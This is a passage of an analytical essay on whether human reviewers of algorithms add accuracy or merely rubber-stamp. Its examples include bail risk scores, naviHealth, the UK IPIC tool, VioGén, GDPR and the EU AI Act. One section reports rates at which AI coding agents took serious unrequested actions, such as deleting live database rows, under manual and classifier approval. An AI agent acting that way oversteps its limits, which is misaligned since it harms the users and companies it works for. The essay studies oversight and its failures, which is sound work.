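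Weak participants in the first experiment reached a sensitivity of only 2.0 with the help of the strong aid, which had a sensitivity of 2.3 by itself, so they would have done better to copy its light. With a balanced threshold, the aid alone would be right about 87% of the time, the participants using it about 84%, and the participants alone about 69%. The aid helped them a great deal, but their own contribution took away some of the benefit. By the entropy measure, they had more influence than a rational operator would have had, but the extra influence consisted largely of mistakes.

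Participants judged their own contribution fairly accurately. But the task was simple, they repeated it a hundred times with each aid, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right, which many operators never do.

### The human share in bail decisions

Neither Douer and Meyer nor the researchers in Dane County calculated a human share for the judges there. The figures below come from applying the formula to the trial's published counts, where Y is the score's recommendation and Z is the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail.

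Judges who saw the score imposed cash bail in 25.6% of cases, which gives an entropy of 0.82 bits. When the recommendation was a signature bond, they imposed cash bail in 11.4% of cases, which leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty. When it was cash bail, they followed it about half the time, which leaves almost exactly 1 bit. Weighting these by the number of cases (613 and 335) gives an average of 0.68 bits. The same steps work for the cases in which the judge didn't see the score:

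| | Judge saw the score | Judge did not see the score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the decision, H(Z) | 0.82 bits | 0.82 bits |
| Uncertainty once the recommendation is known, H(Z given Y) | 0.68 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Human share | 0.83 | 0.91 |

In the right-hand column, the judge decided alone, so the score can't have contributed anything, yet her share is only 0.91. The measure assigns the other 0.09 to the machine because the judge and the formula use some of the same evidence, such as the criminal record. When the judge sees the score, the machine's apparent share is 0.17, but about half of that would be there even if she hadn't seen it. The drop in her share from 0.91 to 0.83 is a better estimate of the effect of showing her the score.

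Shared evidence matters less in the weapon example because Douer and Meyer assumed that the operator and the system observe different things. That assumption is often false in courts and hospitals. A radiologist who reads the same scans as a program could have a calculated share close to zero even if she never looked at its output.

Randomness in an operator's decisions also raises her share. A rational operator departs from the system because she knows something it doesn't or wants a different outcome, but a real one may depart from it because she is tired. A judge who decided every case by tossing a coin would have a share of 1, since the recommendation would not help predict her decision. A judge who read every recommendation and did the opposite would have a share of 0. If a judge released everyone, both entropies would be zero and the share would be undefined.

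Researchers could estimate how much of an operator's share is noise by giving them the same case twice, some weeks apart. If a radiologist sees the same scan with the same software mark both times but reports a bleed only the first time, her knowledge of the patient can't explain the difference.

### Judges who override a risk score

Even without noise, the entropy measure would not show whether the operator's contribution improved the outcome. The most detailed evidence on this for bail decisions comes from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023). *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based formula rated each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations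 to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

A simple comparison of outcomes would be unfair to some judges. One who releases more people than the formula recommends will see more of them miss court, even if she is excellent at judging risk, because she has chosen to be lenient. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the formula at her own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The effect of her discretion is

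ΔM = M(judge) − M(formula),

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct, meaning that they miss court or are arrested for a new crime. A positive ΔM means that she chose whom to release less accurately than the formula would have.

M(formula) is hard to measure because it includes people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if free. Angelova and colleagues estimate it using the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, one judge releases 80%, of whom 14% commit misconduct, and another releases 90%, of whom 15% do. Both judges see similar people, so the trend suggests that about 16% would commit misconduct if a judge released them all. The researchers drew such a line through all the judges' results for each of many score cutoffs, and adjusted for chance variation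 between judges.

The random assignment is essential. With no information about how many of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, the share of judges who do worse than the formula could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues used the method to find that judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15% relative to the mean. Around 90% of judges did worse than the formula and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random ones. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show which group a judge belongs to, so a court could not use them to decide whose overrides to allow.

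The better judges overrode the formula about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked alike on paper, so override rates would not have distinguished the two groups. To find out what did, the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict each group's release decisions from the information the risk formula used. The better judges' actual decisions were more accurate than the predicted ones, which suggests that they knew something useful that the formula left out. The weaker judges did worse than predicted by the same comparison, so whatever else they were responding to made their decisions less accurate.

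In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The weaker judges also became stricter with other defendants after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that case gave them almost no information about the other defendants' risk.

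In Dane County, by contrast, the score alone would have done worse than the judges, but the comparisons differ. The Dane County score recommended cash bail more often than judges imposed it, which accounts for some of its unnecessary bail orders. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by holding the release rate constant. The judges also worked differently. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything beyond the formula's inputs.

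Not every way of following the formula more often would improve judges' results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. More people went to jail, which made a large difference to them, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

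### People with AI and AI alone

Studies in other fields also find that people often fail to improve on the system they supervise. In a 2021 review, Hemmer and colleagues identified 53 articles that reported the performance of people alone, the algorithm alone and people assisted by the algorithm. The assisted people performed best in only 16. The count is now old, and it gives small and large studies equal weight.

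Many laboratory tasks also make it hard for people to add anything. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that in experiments on criminal risk, for example, participants usually receive the same few facts as the algorithm. A participant with no other information can beat the algorithm only by using those facts better.

Angelova and colleagues cite mixed results from hiring and medicine. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. Software predictions made radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information.

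Whether an operator improves on the system depends on the same three quantities that produce the acceptance rate: the share of recommendations that are bad (b), the share of good ones she rejects (f) and the share of bad ones she stops (s). Compared with letting everything through, she gains b × s by stopping bad recommendations and loses (1 − b) × f by rejecting good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and stopping a bad recommendation always leads to the right decision, she improves accuracy when

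b > f / (f + s).

The trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan had no group in which the language model decided alone, but its results can illustrate how that would have turned out. Doctors who always copied the advice would have been right every time in the group with error-free advice and half the time in the other. The doctors were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Compared with copying, they lost 9.5 percentage points in the first group and gained 26 in the second, although nothing suggests that the second group was more skilled.

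If f is 9.5% and s is about 62%, the estimate for the altered cases, the break-even point is 13%. Doctors like these would improve the results of a model that was wrong more often than that, but worsen the results of a more accurate one. With a model that was wrong 5% of the time, they would be right in about 89% of cases, compared with 95% for the model alone. This assumes they would catch the same share of errors when errors were rare, which is optimistic if people become less watchful.

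The break-even point also depends on how bad each mistake is. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the same doctors reduce total harm whenever the model is wrong more than about 1.5% of the time. With a model that was wrong in 5% of cases, they would lower both accuracy and total harm. Someone has to decide that a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, because that ratio can't be derived from accuracy measurements.

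A hospital can have doctors check some decisions rather than all or none. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of bail decisions in which replacing judges with an algorithm only where the judges made systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. Whether replacing them everywhere was also better depended on what one assumed about the goals of bail policy.

### Harm under manual and automatic approval

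Among flagged Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is the closest thing in software to a comparison of results with and without the operator.

An AI model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 0 meant a reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures are for severity 7 and above, and Anthropic reports that auto mode did better at every level it tested.

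Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm is in all sessions. If there were 10,000 sessions of each kind and the safety systems flagged 100 of each, about six of the flagged manual sessions and two of the flagged auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm. If the systems flagged 300 auto-mode sessions instead, about seven of those would, slightly more than the six manual ones. The order reverses once auto-mode sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely as manual ones to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind there were or what share it flagged. It also included only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis, and these users may not be typical.

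Whether a session is flagged could depend on the mode. If the classifier blocks an agent's attempt at something dangerous, a safety system may flag the session because of the attempt. Such sessions would add to auto mode's total of flagged sessions without adding any harm, and so lower its rate of harm. Sessions in which a user refused a dangerous command would lower the manual rate in the same way, but users refuse far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier blocks.

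Model grading adds uncertainty because the grader had to infer what the user wanted. In a manual session, the user may have approved the exact command that did the damage. Anthropic evidently doesn't treat this approval as an explicit request, which is reasonable when the user clicked without reading. But some users may have known what the command would do and wanted it done, even if they hadn't mentioned it earlier. If the grader counted these cases as unrequested, the manual rate is too high. Anthropic could check this by having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

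Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and those who follow this advice will do their most dangerous work under manual approval. An action can hardly reach severity 7 unless the agent has access to something important, so this alone could produce a higher rate of such actions under manual approval. Auto mode, however, lets agents run for longer, which gives them more opportunities to do harm in each session. Anthropic reports that adopters on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, although they too chose the mode and may have been more productive anyway.

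A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic could randomly assign new users to one of the two modes, then compare serious harm per completed task across all their sessions, flagged or not. The trial would also need a third group in which neither a person nor a classifier approved the actions, because the published comparison covers only two kinds of check. Even if manual approval prevents less harm than the classifier, it might still prevent a good deal compared with no check.

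### Authority without greater accuracy

Operators can have authority over an outcome even when they add no accuracy. Most overrides by the judges in the mid-Atlantic city were no better than random, yet each one determined whether a person went to jail. The judges' judgement was often poor, which is a reason to ask whether they should have that authority.

Average accuracy can also leave out an operator's values. Suppose a judge agrees with the formula about who is riskier than whom but believes that courts jail too many people, so she releases everyone except the riskiest 5%. Even if she overrides the formula in a tenth of her cases, her ΔM is zero, because Angelova and colleagues compare her with the formula at her own release rate. This is the right result for a measure of predictive skill, but it leaves out her choice of how much risk to accept, which decides how many defendants go free.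 Values also mattered in Douer and Meyer's second experiment. When a strong aid's priorities differed from their own, weak participants relied on it much less, and their share rose from 43% to 85%.

An average can obscure rare exceptions. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) calculates the operator's share of responsibility at a cheese factory in Israel, where a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty and the operator starts an automatic cleaning cycle. About one alert in 4,000 is false. If the operator obeys a false alert, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels, whereas walking to the tank and finding it empty causes a delay that costs 750 shekels.

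Operators estimated that, about 90% of the time, they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator believes that the tank still holds milk, the alert is right in 99.8% of cases. Checking then costs 748 shekels on average, compared with 11 for obeying the alert. The operator should therefore always obey, so his calculated share is zero.

The result depends on treating his memory as equally reliable for every tank. With these costs, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%. A full tank lasts four hours on average, so an operator who had filled the tank half an hour earlier would have strong evidence that the alert was false. He might have such evidence only once in several years, but he should then overrule the sensor, and a calculation based on his average memory doesn't show this.

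Douer and colleagues also described to five employees a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held him fully responsible, partly because he could have called the supervisor, who had filled the tank. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but their disagreement illustrates how an organisation can expect an operator to catch a false alert while giving him strong reasons to follow the system.

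The power to stop a system may also go unmeasured. An operator who approves every recommendation of a reliable system for ten years has a share of zero and adds no accuracy. If she would switch it off as soon as it began to fail, she still controls whether it keeps running. The ResQu model can't include this control because it assumes that the system's behaviour doesn't change. But an operator who would never notice a failure could have the same record of approvals. A company could find out which kind of operator it has by simulating a failure and seeing whether she intervenes.

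People may also care whether a human makes the decisions that affect them, regardless of how much she adds to accuracy. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human judge. The difference disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, except among Black liberal participants, for whom it only shrank.

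If courts need people to accept their decisions, this supports keeping a judge even where her overrides don't reduce misconduct. But the difference disappeared even when the person's review was minimal. Participants were responding to that person's formal authority, so a court could gain their trust by adding a judge who approves every recommendation without reading the file.

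## Whether operators are free to disagree

Doctors override about four in five drug-interaction alerts, while staff in Polish job centres changed fewer than one in a hundred of the results that a scoring system gave them. A doctor can usually dismiss an alert with a click or two, whereas the Polish staff worried about how their supervisors would react. An override rate counts only the disagreements that operators act on, and acting on them can be difficult or risky. The difference in rates therefore doesn't prove that the Polish system was better or that its users had weaker judgement.

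A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an operator believes that a recommendation is wrong with probability p. Overriding it costs her c in extra work. If she overrides it and it was right, she suffers a penalty k, and if she accepts it and it was wrong, she suffers a penalty m. Overriding is better for her when

p > (c + k) / (m + k).

An operator might face a penalty of 10 for accepting a wrong recommendation and the same penalty for overriding a correct one. If overriding takes no extra work, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If the extra work is as bad for her as a penalty of 4, she has to be 70% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If her employer also halves the penalty for accepting a wrong recommendation, because "the system said so" is a good excuse, she has to be 93% sure. Once the extra work is worse for her than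 that halved penalty, she accepts recommendations that she knows are wrong.

Two offices can have the same override rate for different reasons. In one, staff think 2% of recommendations are wrong and override them all. In the other, they think 20% are wrong and override only a tenth of those. To tell the offices apart, researchers could ask staff in confidence what they would have decided if nobody would have held the decision against them.

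### Measuring the cost of disagreement

An employer's records and software contain most of the evidence:

| Cost | What to record | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps | Clicks, written reasons and minutes needed to accept and to reject | Override rates with and without the extra steps |
| Conformity targets | The target and what happens to staff who miss it | Whether results cluster just inside the permitted range |
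| Caseload | Cases per shift and the time a rejection takes | The same operator's override rate on busy and quiet days |
| Reversal by supervisors | Share of overrides that supervisors reverse | Share of acceptances that they reverse |
| Penalties | Discipline after an override turns out to be wrong | Discipline after an acceptance turns out to be wrong |

Caseload can limit the override rate. If accepting a case takes two minutes, rejecting one takes twelve, and an operator must finish 200 cases in eight hours, accepting them all would take 400 of her 480 minutes. Each rejection adds ten minutes, so she has time to reject at most eight cases, or 4%, however many errors she sees.

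### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

NaviHealth, owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages care after a hospital stay for patients on privately run Medicare plans. It predicts how many days of care a patient will need with an algorithm called nH Predict, which is not a language model. According to Ars Technica, which drew on documents that the health news site STAT obtained, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days, and narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Those who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager said that naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork, so her case doesn't show whether disagreeing with the algorithm would have been enough to get her fired.

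STAT describes the 1% target as an overall one, which would leave more room in a single case than a 1% limit on each stay. The algorithm predicted 16.6 days for one patient, and 1% of that is four hours. For 100 patients with that prediction, 1% is 16.6 days in total, enough to double one patient's stay. A case manager who wanted to give several patients much longer would still have to send others home early. She could depart from the prediction in every case and meet the target, so a count of overrides would not capture the pressure on her. Researchers would have to measure how far stays departed from the predictions in each direction.

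Supervisors also seem to have overruled employees who disagreed with the algorithm. STAT (2023) reports that in 2021 employees complained that superiors were blocking their efforts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several of the patients were still so ill that they needed daily infusions for infections.

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, not on nH Predict. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and help with planning a patient's discharge. Even if the prediction isn't a formal criterion for coverage, a target can leave case managers with little freedom. There is also some evidence that the prediction was used in coverage assessments. Ross and Herman, who investigated the company for STAT, found that a naviHealth medical director cited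 the 16.6-day prediction when asserting that the patient no longer qualified. The records don't establish that he would have decided differently without it.

Patients' families sued in Minnesota in 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the prediction. If true, this would be direct evidence of the penalty k in the model. UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit. In February 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed.

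### Reasons required only for rejection

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies fixed rules to immigration records to recommend which case a caseworker should deal with next and what action to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained parts of the training material after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Its report *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It argues that officials with a backlog will therefore tend to accept recommendations.

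Having to give reasons clearly makes rejecting a recommendation more work. The longer period for changes is harder to interpret. It could reassure an official that she can easily correct a mistaken rejection, or it could give a manager more time to overturn her decision. Asking for reasons also has a legitimate use, because the people who maintain the rules can learn from them where the rules fail. The Home Office could keep that benefit and remove most of the imbalance by choosing a random sample of recommendations and requiring reasons for accepting those too. If officials rejected more of the recommendations in that sample than in the rest, the extra work had been suppressing disagreement.

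The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK, includes the Home Office's reply. The Home Office said that staff are encouraged to reject inappropriate recommendations and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. This gives them another chance to stop a mistake, though they may just copy the recommendation across. Staff could also still be under pressure from a target for cases completed.

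The ICO accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents. It examined the user guides and the Home Office's explanations and did not examine how staff behave. Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about what the tool is for. Privacy International says the training materials mention bail conditions and deportations, while the Home Office says IPIC only ranks cases and doesn't recommend whether to grant or refuse an application or bail.

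Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, used in electronic monitoring. In a statement published by Privacy International, representatives of affected migrants said that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons. If officials need to write reasons only when they reject a recommendation, we would expect both careful and careless officials to accept recommendations without explanation. The missing reasons also leave the records without evidence of human judgement in the cases where someone might question whether officials exercised any.

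The tool was still in dispute in October 2026, when *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, listed it among the AI systems being tried or used in the immigration system. The Home Office replied that AI doesn't replace human decisions, according to UA.News (*ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*).

### Risk scores in Spain and job-seeker profiles in Poland

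Spanish police use VioGén, a points-based system, to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level determines how much protection she receives. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases, and reported that they could raise the level but not lower it. The other 5% therefore includes only cases where officers raised the level. An officer who thought a level was too high had to keep it and would count as having agreed.

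Raising a woman's risk level commits the police to more work, which discourages the override that matters most for her safety. The New York Times reported in 2024 that VioGén had rated 55 of the women in a judicial review of 98 killings as being at negligible or low risk. Those deaths don't give an error rate, because the system rates most women at these levels and most of them survive. Spanish officials told the newspaper that police are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it. That training doesn't reduce the extra work that comes with raising the level.

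Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. A computer sorted each person into one of three profiles based on a questionnaire, and the profile limited which kinds of help the job centre could offer. The labour ministry presented the result as advice that staff could change. According to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, staff changed 0.58% of profiles. The report attributes this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the first two discourage staff from acting when they disagree. Staff who believe the computer is objective may not disagree at all, and giving them more time would not change that belief.

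The override rate doesn't show how many profiles were wrong, but if 5% were, staff corrected at most 12% of the errors. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, rather than a ministry, had to define what data the system used. That objection would have applied even if staff had reviewed every profile carefully.

### When European law counts a person as involved

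Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. The word "solely" excludes decisions with real human involvement, so organisations have a reason to put a person at the end of the process. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article but keeping "solely".

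European data-protection regulators warned in their 2018 guidelines that token review isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation can document her authority with a job description, but to show that she considered the data, it needs to know what she had open and for how long. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim would be hard to reconcile with this standard.

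In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay debts, had argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. Under that view, the applicant would have little protection, because the bank usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score.

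The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. This finding is more informative than an overall agreement rate, because a good score doesn't guarantee a loan and a bank may refuse for other reasons. But it still measures agreement, and a loan officer might have refused the same people without the score after seeing their unpaid debts. Comparing loan decisions made with and without the score, as the Dane County trial did for bail, would show how strongly the bank draws on it.

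Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the review was much more than a symbolic act. It noted that Uber had not shown how qualified the reviewers were or given the drivers a personal hearing. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review". The courts disagreed largely because the appeal court expected Uber to prove what its reviewers did. To do so, a company in Uber's position would need case notes, evidence of the reviewers' expertise, and examples of flagged drivers whom they cleared.

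### The UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with new rules, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and assessors must consider how far profiling determined the result. The test also matters less than it did, because organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Strict limits remain for decisions that use special category data, such as health or ethnicity. The ICO has updated its guidance on such data, including its use in automated decisions, to reflect the Act, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

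The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement in detail, although ministers can do so by regulation. The ICO's older guidance on AI is more specific. Under it, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers should also have the authority to override the system and feel confident that they won't be penalised for doing so. This comes closest to a legal test of whether reviewers are penalised for disagreeing. An employer could meet it with records of what happened to staff after overrides, and a target like the one reported at naviHealth would count heavily against the employer.

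California's privacy regulator has rules on automated decision-making technology that apply when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision, such as one about jobs, loans or housing, without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions must comply from January 2027.

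A planted-error test could help show whether a reviewer can interpret the output, and logs could show whether she opened the other information. Authority is the weak point because the naviHealth case managers could, on paper, recommend a longer stay, and under a narrow reading of the rules that would be enough. An earlier draft also covered systems that substantially assist a human decision, but the regulator dropped that provision. A business is now exempt from the rules altogether if its reviewers meet all three conditions, however much the system influences them.

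### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and migration, rather than using human involvement to decide whether its rules apply. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, and they now start in December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

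Article 14 mostly covers what a system's design makes possible. A provider can demonstrate a working stop button without showing that anyone would press it in time, and the Act sets no minimum share of errors that operators must catch. The duty to give operators authority and support goes further, and caseloads, reversals and disciplinary records would all help show whether it is met. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a caseworker who has time to reject only eight recommendations a day lacks support, even if the software lets her reject all of them.

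### Whether oversight requirements can work

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He claims that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to wrong advice and often make results worse when they override the algorithm. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise algorithms that agencies should not be using, since a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe and gives the agency and the vendor someone else to blame. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review this before deployment.

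Gaube and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis. They write, citing Green, that oversight can fail easily and may sometimes be beyond human ability. But they think organisations can make oversight effective by choosing and training overseers, giving them time and resources, and making clear who is responsible for what. They also don't expect one person to catch everything. A radiologist corrects a single report, developers can look for patterns across thousands of cases, and a compliance officer can require the hospital to have the system retrained.

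The dispute is over whether operators fail because of human limits or because of their working conditions. NaviHealth and the Polish job centres are poor evidence of human limits, since staff there had reasons to stay silent about errors they noticed. The two cases support Green's second claim much better, because each organisation could point to an employee with the final say while making it hard for that employee to exercise it.

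Experiments give his first claim more support, because nobody punishes the participants for disagreeing. Wrong advice still misled many of the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan and even very experienced radiologists, so training, expertise and freedom from penalties don't guarantee adequate oversight.

Green's demand for evidence before deployment is compatible with Gaube and colleagues' framework, which judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An agency could run a pilot with planted errors, realistic caseloads and the usual consequences for overriding the algorithm. If reviewers stopped too few of the errors, the agency could improve their working conditions and repeat the test. The two positions differ mainly on what should happen if the agency keeps failing. Green would not let it justify using the algorithm by citing its human reviewers, whereas Gaube and colleagues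 list as an open question what should happen when effective oversight is impossible.

### Token overrides

If a regulator set a minimum override rate to prevent rubber-stamping, operators could meet it without judging anything. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 1% are wrong, and operators must override at least 5%. Operators who pick 500 at random would, on average, override 495 correct recommendations and stop only five of the 100 errors. A colleague who overrode all 100 errors and nothing else would have an override rate of 1% and miss the minimum.

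Operators would probably override where it causes the least trouble, for instance by changing the order of two routine cases or shortening a deadline by a day, and leave the disputed decisions alone. A company defending itself in a case like Uber's could then present an acceptable override rate as proof of human involvement. The requirement would also become harder to meet honestly as the system improved, since operators would have fewer errors to find.

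A required catch rate on planted errors would be harder to satisfy this way, if the test also penalises rejecting good recommendations. The test would still miss an operator who stops obvious planted errors but stays silent when disagreeing would annoy her manager. To detect that, an inspector could check a sample of real overrides to see whether they took effect, who reversed them, and what happened to the people who made them.
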